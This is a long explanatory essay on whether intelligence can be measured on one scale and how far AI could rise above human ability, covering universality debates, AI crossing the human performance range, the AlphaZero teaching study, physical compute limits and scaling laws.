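The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher.

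Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A machine with a built-in instruction for playing chess would make chess one of the simplest environments.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can completely change the results. They construct reference machines that give a lot of weight to an environment where an agent loses all future reward as soon as it departs from some chosen behaviour. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call these machines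 unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

Critics also dispute the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones that take fewer. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, see no good reason to think that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Legg and Hutter answer that nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some have to count for less. That is true, but it doesn't show that the complex ones should count for less.

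Even with a perfect choice of weights and machine, the formula would not help much with extrapolation. The score can never be higher than 1, so by this measure nothing could be twice as intelligent as an agent that scored 0.6. The formula also measures reward across imaginary environments, so a small improvement in the score might bring a lot of real-world power or hardly any.

### Does the argument need a single scale?

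Many sceptics think the search for one number is a mistake, because minds have many abilities that don't rise together. Current AI is a good example. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists many tasks on which AI systems overtook human experts between 2023 and 2026, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. It also finds that humans were still well ahead in other respects, such as staying reliable over long tasks, dealing with new problems and learning from few examples. Anyone who combines these abilities into one score has to decide how much strength in one makes up for weakness in another, and there is no obviously right way to do that.

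The best reply is that one mind can be better than another without any such decision. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best athlete under any points system. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence similarly requires superiority in virtually every domain that matters. Human abilities are also more correlated than the objection suggests. As Brock acknowledges, the psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that a child who scored high on one type of mental test was more likely to score high on others. But this correlation describes differences among people, and a machine's abilities could follow a different pattern.

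The reply works for the possibility claim but not for the power claim, which says that the next gap in power would be comparable to the last one. An athlete can win all ten events by large or small margins, so winning them all doesn't show that the gaps are comparable.

### A single case

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the argument has "a sample size of 1" and looks for other animals of differing intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with lions and leopards and are presumably cleverer than either, but they don't control the big cats' lives, and the cats sometimes kill them. There seems to be no general rule that the cleverest animal in a place dominates the others. The post concludes that humans differ qualitatively from all other animals, and that it is an open question whether AI would differ from humans in a similar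 way.

Humans also dominate gorillas, wolves and leopards, but these are not independent cases, because the same species wins each time. Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans spread into their territory, are not clearly a better case, because their brains were about as large as ours and nobody knows how much less intelligent they were, if at all.

A supporter of the argument can reply that chimpanzees and leopards are both below the level at which intelligence becomes a clear advantage. One commenter on the post suggests that this level is the ability to make better weapons than other animals grow. Below it, a large brain uses a lot of energy without protecting the animal from leopards. This reply is plausible, but it changes the argument. If intelligence brings great power only at certain thresholds, a superintelligence would have comparable power over humans only if there were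 another threshold above us.

The one case also suffers from a selection effect, because only a species that has already become powerful will wonder how it did so. If animals slowly became cleverer on a thousand planets, but the extra intelligence achieved very little on 999 of them, everyone who wrote about the question would live on the remaining planet. They would see a spectacular leap in their own past, just as they would if all thousand planets had produced one. The fact that the leap happened to them therefore tells them little about how often greater intelligence leads to such a leap.

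The human case still has some value as evidence despite the selection effect. Anyone able to ask the question must come from a lineage that became powerful, but that could have taken a brain fifty times larger, or hundreds of millions of years. Our ancestors needed roughly three times as many neurons and about six million years, which is evidence that the step from ape to human was biologically small. It is weaker evidence about whether another such step exists.

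### Three points and several curves

Suppose intelligence did have a scale. A rough substitute is the encephalisation quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Alexander gives it as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Power has no accepted scale either, so this example uses invented scores of 0 for mice, 1 for chimpanzees and 100 for humans. The task is to predict the power of a mind with a quotient of 22.5, three times the human figure, just as the human figure is three times the chimpanzee's.

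| Curve | How well it fits the three animals | Forecast at 22.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best straight line | Misses the chimpanzee by 17 points, the mouse by 12 and the human by 5 | About 325 |
| Threshold: almost no power below it, 100 above it | Within a point | 100 |
| Levelling-off curve with a ceiling of 200 | Within a point | 200 |
| Levelling-off curve with a ceiling of 10,000 | Within a point | Almost 10,000 |
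| The same curve with no ceiling | Within a point | 100 million |

The levelling-off curves rise slowly, then steeply, then flatten near the ceiling. The straight line fits worst, which is some reason to discard it, but the remaining forecasts range from no gain to a millionfold gain. Data from the three animals cannot narrow this range, because the curves separate only above the human level. Adding more animals would help very little. Dolphins, for example, have a quotient of about 4 and no more power than chimpanzees, which helps locate a threshold between 4 and 7.5 but doesn't show what happens above 7.5.

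It isn't clear what counts as an equal step. Alexander notes that the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human if we compare ratios (5 against 3), but smaller if we compare differences (2 against 5). If the next step adds five units instead of tripling the quotient, the quotient reaches 12.5 instead of 22.5, and the straight line gives about 172.

One way to choose between curves is to prefer the simplest. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, which Legg and Hutter consider the intelligent choice, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Dominitz and Manski reply that "simple" is vague and that researchers could instead report what follows from every plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence. Choosing the simple rule works well in intelligence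 tests because the people who write them have simple rules in mind. Nobody designed the relation between brains and power to follow a simple rule, so Dominitz and Manski's advice seems better here, even though it means accepting a very wide range of predictions.

Researchers who track AI have many data points, yet their trends still change direction. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, the units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The best score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that it began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Extending the earlier line would have predicted only a little over half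 of the progress in the following two years.

*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* used different scales and found almost entirely linear trends, with no sign of a break. Both results could be correct, because the same progress can look straight on one scale and bent on another when the units are arbitrary.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky claims that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on any scale that also includes chimpanzees. This is easier to test than most claims about the scale. If he is right, a machine that improves steadily should spend a long time below the human range and then cross it very quickly. Alexander imagines an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040, and Einstein the next day. He found this convincing until he saw data from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group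 that studies the future of AI.

AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. The table draws on AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. ImageNet is a test of recognising what is in a photograph. The StarCraft estimate comes from an AI Impacts summary (2020).

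| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to best humans or beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 4 | About 38 |
| Go | Up to 19 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Not given | About 20, to high professional level |
| ImageNet | More than 14, to the level of an untrained person | 3, to the level of a trained person |

Progress in board games looks nothing like Yudkowsky's picture. Chess programs could match a beginner almost at once but took half a century to overtake the best players. ImageNet does fit the picture, since programs took a long time to reach the human range and then crossed it quickly. How fast progress seems also depends on where one starts counting. As late as September 2015, no computer had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game, and in March 2016 one beat Lee Sedol, among the best players in the world,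 by four games to one. This progress looks sudden if one starts in 2015, but much less so if one starts in 1997, when the best program needed an eleven-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why AI need not cross the range of human intelligence quickly, even if human brains are all similar. The analogy is a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can barely move because of a broken fuel tank. Fixing one might take an afternoon, but someone whose first car goes two miles an hour is still far from having a rocket car. Similarly, differences between people may come largely from harmful mutations that stop a good design from working properly. If so, the slowest human brain would still contain nearly all of the design work that a machine's builders have yet to do.

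Alexander thinks Grace's explanation is incomplete because it doesn't say why the gap between an average person and Einstein should be large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. He considers whether people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things, like a powerful computer that can only do sums inside a video game. This would explain why people vary so widely at chess, but he points out that they also differ greatly at driving, which relies on eyesight and coordination, and brains are good at both. Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average stays within the human range for a long time, though he finds it odd that this should happen so often.

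Alexander's last suggestion is that the human range really is enormous. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference not much less than that between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. He compares humans to whales, which account for most of the variation in animal size because once a way of building very large animals had evolved, they could keep getting larger. If intelligence is like that, Einstein could be as far above an average person as the average person is above a mouse. Brain volume is weak evidence for this, since it predicts ability poorly within a species.

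Language models are crossing the human range faster than chess programs did. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) places people and models on one scale of technical and scientific skill. The average human scores 0.55, an expert in the field 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. The human range is therefore wide, with top performers as far above experts as experts are above the average human. The best models passed average humans in late 2022 and experts in 2025, and are forecast to reach top performers in October 2027. The whole crossing would then take about five years. However, the data on human performance are sparse, and the forecast depends on extending a trend line.

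Other abilities have advanced at different rates. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with four. It estimates that the best models did not reach the level of a skilled generalist at agentic tasks, in which a system acts on its own over many steps, until about the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed the average person but not human experts.

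Five years is far longer than the single day Alexander imagined, but short compared with the seven decades researchers had spent on AI. The recent record therefore fits Yudkowsky's picture better than the board games do. However, none of these times measures the distance between two minds, because they also depend on how much money and computing power people put into the work. If investment is growing fast enough, AI can cross a wide range of ability quickly.

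A wide human range would not be very reassuring about superintelligence. Alexander points out that if people are so far above chimpanzees, evolution covered an immense distance in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admitted in 2017 that chess engines and self-driving cars did not fit this comparison, since each improvement took a lot of work. Language models fit it better, because developers have improved them largely by adding data and computing power. But if Altman is right that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal gain requires multiplying the resources by the same factor again.

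## Have humans crossed a threshold with nothing of the same kind beyond it?

If intelligence brings great power only at certain thresholds, the argument from chimpanzees works only if there is another threshold above the human level. Some people think there isn't one because they accept a thesis called universality, which holds that a mind able to reason abstractly can, with enough time and memory, understand anything that can be understood. On this view, humans have already crossed the last threshold, which chimpanzees have not reached. A superintelligence might think faster, remember more and run as many copies, but it could not understand anything that people couldn't also understand with enough time and memory. Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence would still be possible, but his quality form would amount to much more speed and memory.

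### The argument from computers

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other if somebody writes the other machine's rules on its tape. Computers have become much faster since then, but nobody has built one that can compute something a universal Turing machine could not. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could follow the same rules by hand. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives this as the reason some experts think the human level is special. If people can already carry out every possible computation, a superintelligence could not belong to a higher class of computer.

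But this can't be what separates humans from chimpanzees. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing and the best-known defender of universality, accepts that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. So the difference must lie in the brain's "software", the way it learns and thinks. Turing's proof doesn't show that human software is universal.

Deutsch therefore makes a second argument, about explanations, in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum thread *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes at length. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no tool could overcome it, Rees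 is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch also considers whether another mind might have special hardware for some kind of insight. He answers that such hardware would work by sending signals to the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could send the same signals and give a person the same ability.

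The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from "explicable" to "explicable to us". Something could have an explanation that only some minds can follow. Ten million years ago no animal on Earth could understand quantum theory, yet atoms were not supernatural. Deutsch can reply that people would follow the explanation too once they had added the right hardware, but that is a claim about people with altered brains and leaves open what anyone could understand today. He is also more tentative about AI than his reply to Rees suggests. He calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like a person, and thinks it conceivable that there are other levels of universality.

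### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky takes the opposite view. In 1975 he distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In his later book *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, he defends the distinction on biological grounds. The genes that let an embryo grow into a human also prevent it from growing into an insect, and he expects the mind's abilities to have limits for the same kind of reason. The philosopher Boudry, who rejects this view, summarises it with the example of a dog, which will never understand prime numbers however patiently someone explains them.

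In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds are "cognitively closed" to whatever links the brain to consciousness, meaning that our ways of forming concepts can't reach it. We know experiences only through introspection and brain cells only by observing them. In his view, a theory built from either source stays within that source's terms and so can't explain the link. He still thinks a true and entirely natural theory of it exists.

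But scientists have often reached concepts that neither their senses nor introspection supplied. Physicists arrived at curved spacetime, for example, through mathematics. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that being unable to grasp a theory intuitively is different from being unable to reach it at all. Almost everyone finds quantum mechanics bizarre, but physicists can state it, test it and build lasers with it. McGinn also argues from the idea that the mind consists of separate modules with limited jobs, but Pérez finds these arguments inconclusive.

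It would be hard to find direct evidence for or against mysteries, meaning problems that humans can't solve. An unsolved problem may just be difficult, so it can't confirm that mysteries exist. McGinn adds in *Interrogative Closure* that people might be unable even to ask the right question, and wouldn't notice. They would be like a child who asks why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. Because this is possible, even a long record of successful science can't rule mysteries out.

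### Following rules without understanding them

A person might be able to carry out any computation and still not understand it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese messages. By following the rules, he could write sensible replies without understanding a word.

A commenter on the forum thread about Deutsch gives a more ordinary example. He says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false on which computer circuits depend, and could have performed every step. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and if he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again. He accepts that he could come to understand anything if somebody slowly added better hardware to his brain, but he doubts that this improved version of himself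 could explain it all to his present self.

This objection refutes the simple argument from Turing machines. It is weaker against Deutsch's argument, because he treats explaining as something more than computing. But that view leaves him without a proof, because there is no theorem about explanations like Turing's theorem about computations. His remaining evidence is the impressive record of people explaining things that once seemed hopeless.

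### What some people never learn

If human minds are universal, every healthy adult should be able to learn quantum computing. Patel raised this with Deutsch, saying that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and could not total a bank deposit slip. This overstates the result of the 1992 survey, in which many people at that level could total a deposit slip. About a quarter of the people at that level were also immigrants who may still have been learning English. Still, many adults never master school algebra after years of lessons.

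Deutsch says that hardware can't be what holds so many people back. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Patel then points out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share in a way that affects their scores.

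That is possible, but Patel is right that it is a less natural explanation than an inherited difference in how easily people learn. Deutsch's theory is also hard to test, because whenever someone fails to learn something, he can attribute it to culture or a lack of interest. If some healthy people really can't learn certain things, then either only some humans are universal or universality comes in degrees, in which case other minds may have more of it than we do. A defender could say that slow learners would master these things in three hundred years. This saves the thesis, but only as a claim about what people could learn if they lived much longer.

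### When a difference of degree is enough

Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 15 cities, including his own. He has 14 choices for the first stop, then 13, and so on, so there are 14 × 13 × … × 1 = 87,178,291,200 possible orders. Each route appears twice, once in each direction, which leaves 43,589,145,600 different routes. A person could check them by the same method as a computer, but at one a second without sleep would need about 1,380 years and so would never finish. A computer that checked a billion a second would take 44 seconds.

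Mathematicians published a better method in 1962. It finds the shortest way through each small group of cities and reuses the answers for larger groups. For *n* cities it needs about (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) × 2^(*n*−3) additions. With 15 cities that is roughly 745,000, which a tireless person could do in under nine days at one a second. With 30 cities it is about 109 billion, which would take the same person some 3,450 years.

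The better method saves far more time than most improvements in hardware would, and, as universality predicts, people can understand it once somebody has thought of it. But a mind that regularly found such methods in an afternoon, when people needed decades, would have an enormous advantage even if people could follow all its ideas. Being able to reach the same ideas in a million years wouldn't help anyone competing with it.

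Yampolskiy argues that more speed can produce a new ability. An Intel 286, a computer chip from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, but the same chip could do it if it ran fast enough. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that a dog would not learn chess by thinking faster. Yampolskiy replies that a dog might learn to play decently after thousands of years of training, though he admits this is speculation. If he is right, the gap between dogs and humans is partly one of degree, and a similar gap could also exist between humans and a more capable mind.

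### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn new ideas from a superhuman machine. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new ideas from it and teach them to four grandmasters. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024.

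AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for patterns in the numbers that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. To test whether a concept was useful, they trained an early version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether this version improved on new examples. They removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates at this stage. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those patterns did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

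Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
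| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The extra move was worthwhile because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. The same sacrifice would have lost with the pawn on its original square.

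Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because there were only four participants and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. The human part of the study had no comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions, which would have helped to rule this out. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If it describes the variation among the 13 concepts, it should be at least 0.3, given how much scores rose on some concepts and fell on others. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the paper suggests.

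The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that superhuman knowledge must stay out of human reach. Some of the world's best players learned ideas they had missed after seeing a handful of examples, with no explanation in words. The experiment is weaker evidence that people can learn all such knowledge, because the researchers had chosen concepts that a weaker program could learn, and the grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles. According to the preprint, humans also can't acquire AlphaZero's capacity for calculation.

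### Regularities that only machines could use

The economist Noah Smith suggests another kind of limit in his newsletter Noahpinion (2026). He calls it "cloud laws" when technology can exploit regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp intuitively or explain to someone else. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human communication, with little progress. Then language models learned to write like people, although nobody can fully state the rules they follow. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air might also have such laws, which a machine could use to control them.

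Smith presents this partly as a reply to François Chollet, an AI researcher who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvements make little difference. Chollet also thinks people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as a perfect memory, by using external tools. Smith answers that a group of people can only combine what each member can notice and put into words, whereas a computer can work with the whole pattern at once.

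Cloud laws beyond language are still speculation, and even language is not a clear case, because people may yet find simpler principles in what the models have learned. Machines can also help people understand what machines discover. Smith reports that after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help understand the solution.

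A defender of universality could add that a language model is only a long calculation, which a person could do with pencil and paper. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and needs about two arithmetic operations for each of them to produce one word or part of a word. At one operation a second, a person would need about 11,000 years to do this, and they still wouldn't know why the calculation produced that word.

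## How much room is there above the human brain?

The universality thesis concerns what a mind could understand with unlimited time, so a machine could be far ahead of people even if the thesis is true. How far ahead depends partly on hardware, whose physical limits are fairly well understood, and partly on how much better thinking could become, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Brains and computers

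Computers outdo the brain by enormous factors in several respects, though not in energy use.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Transistors switch billions of times a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
| Size | About 1,350 cubic centimetres | Anything up to a warehouse or more |
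| Power | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one powerful AI chip |
| Working memory | A handful of items | Several books' worth of text for some language models |
| Copying | Impossible so far | Exact, including everything learned |
| Sharing | About 40 bits a second by speech | Billions of bits a second |

Faster signals allow a larger machine. A nerve signal needs at least a millisecond to travel 12 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain. Light in optical fibre travels 200 kilometres in that time, so the two halves of a computer could be in different cities and still communicate as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

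*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes how an operator can pause an AI system, back it up, move it to a better computer or start a thousand copies with the same memories. Identical systems can also pool the adjustments each makes to its network while learning, so all of them benefit from what one learns.

The slowness of human communication may have helped people think abstractly. Genewein and colleagues mention an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form compact, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without this limit might never need such models. Language models seem to pick up many human abstractions from human writing, but it isn't clear that this is enough.

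### Thinking ten thousand times faster

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a machine running on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They start from a transistor switching a billion times a second and a neuron firing a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one firing, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. At that speed, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

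The figure of 1,000 allows for a neuron being more complicated than a switch, since signals vary in strength and other cells can affect them along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors recording the state of each neuron and changing 1,000 times in sequence as the signal passes. They leave out the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. Nobody knows how many steps that takes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it took well over 1,000 in sequence. If it took another 1,000, the advantage would fall to 5,000.

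The estimate also assumes that every part of the artificial brain has its own circuits, all working at once. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At ten transistors per connection, an artificial version would need about 10,000 chips with 100 billion transistors each, which would be a large machine but not an impossible one. Present AI systems instead keep their numbers in memory and spend much of their time moving them to and from the processor. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as a bound on what physics permits, which is a reasonable use of it. It doesn't show that anyone knows which circuits to build, or that the faster thoughts would be any better.

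### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. A memory cell that held either a 0 or a 1 holds a 0 after erasure, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings have to absorb some heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

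$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase a little over 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, turn this into a limit on chips. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their calculation has four steps:

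1. An arithmetical operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases 8. Intermediate steps erase a few more, which makes about 10.
2. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
3. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³ operations per joule.
4. The limit is therefore 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. With 300 erasures per operation, the room shrinks to five orders of magnitude. But the limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing anything, though nobody has yet built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips.

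The same figures give a rough idea of how efficient the brain is. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime's learning at 10²⁴ operations. Spread over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a brain running on 20 watts would perform 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about five times as many as 2025 chips but 1/600,000 of the limit. A machine doing the same work 10,000 times faster would need about a megawatt on those chips and a third of a watt at the limit. Estimates of the brain's computing rate differ by several orders of magnitude, so all these comparisons could be badly off.

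### Software, chips and factories

Better chips are one way to increase effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much room there is to improve software and to increase the number of chips.

| Source of growth | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 13, with a range of 9 to 17 for training |
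| Chip technology | About 2 with the present kind of chip, about 6 in all |
| Chip production using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| Chip production using all the Sun's energy | About 9 more |

The software estimate starts with a hypothetical future model that takes 10²⁹ operations to train. If its computations were about as useful as a brain's, its training would be five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) less efficient than a person's learning. Davidson and colleagues then add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and evolution had to build the brain from cells by blind trial and error.

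AI uses an estimated 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply some 3,000 times. Together, these increases would allow chip production to grow by a factor of 300,000.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the total room for progress at about 24 orders of magnitude on Earth, and 33 with the Sun's entire output. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The software estimate is the largest part of the total and has the weakest evidence. It ranges from 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, a 100-million-fold difference. Davidson and colleagues leave out regulation, and they note that progress could slow long before it reached any physical limit.

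Even so, physical limits are unlikely to stop AI progress in the next few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and software becomes 3 times more efficient. Together these multiply to about 11, which they round down to one order of magnitude a year. The growth in spending would reach a physical limit first. If energy use rose as fast as spending, it would use up the five orders of magnitude of growth available on Earth in about 13 years.

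### What does an order of magnitude buy?

In many of the cases researchers have measured, ability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, much as Altman claimed. So a machine with 24 orders of magnitude more effective compute would not necessarily be more capable by the same factor, and it is unclear what such a factor would mean for capability.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well language models predicted the next piece of text. Prediction error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the remaining error by about 11 per cent. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. On small boards the gains stopped once the programs were playing almost perfectly.

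Epoch's Capabilities Index is broadly similar. GPT-5 came 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 20 points higher. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it grew about 15-fold over those 14 months, so each tenfold increase added about 17 points. But the difference in points doesn't measure how much more the later model could accomplish.

A small gain on such a scale can make a large practical difference. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took around 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, which under Kaplan's formula would lower its prediction error by only 37 per cent. Yet GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 could pass a simulated bar exam. Researchers understand fairly well how compute affects prediction error over the range they have tested, but not how prediction error affects useful ability.

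Genewein and colleagues say that if each new capability requires exponentially more compute, progress will be slow even while compute grows exponentially. If capability grows in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially too. They think either outcome is possible, or anything in between. They also doubt that computing power alone is enough. Even a chess program would fail if it tried to examine every line of play, and it becomes strong by learning which lines to ignore.

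A machine able to improve itself forever could still have a ceiling. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives the example of a system whose intelligence starts at 1. Its first improvement adds ½, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 2. But the example relies on measuring intelligence as a number, and Walsh acknowledges that the apparent speed of growth depends on the scale.

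### Google DeepMind's four routes

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. They mean a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and finishes in a tenth of the time or less. (Without the limit on technology, the experts could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.) The system must meet this bar on virtually all tasks, so one that was as good as the best human expert in every field would still fall short.

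They describe four ways to get there from a machine with the abilities of a typical person, and expect several to happen at once:

- Developers keep increasing computing power, data and the size of models.
- Researchers discover a fundamentally better method, which is almost impossible to forecast.
- Large numbers of human-level systems work together.
- AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones again.

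A group of AI systems might surpass human ability even if no single member were cleverer than a person. If individual systems stopped improving at the human level while effective compute kept growing, operators could run millions of them within a few years. The head of such an organisation could talk to every member at once, which would remove much of the need for managers. But human groups do well partly because their members know different things, and nobody knows how much a group of near-identical copies would gain by working together.

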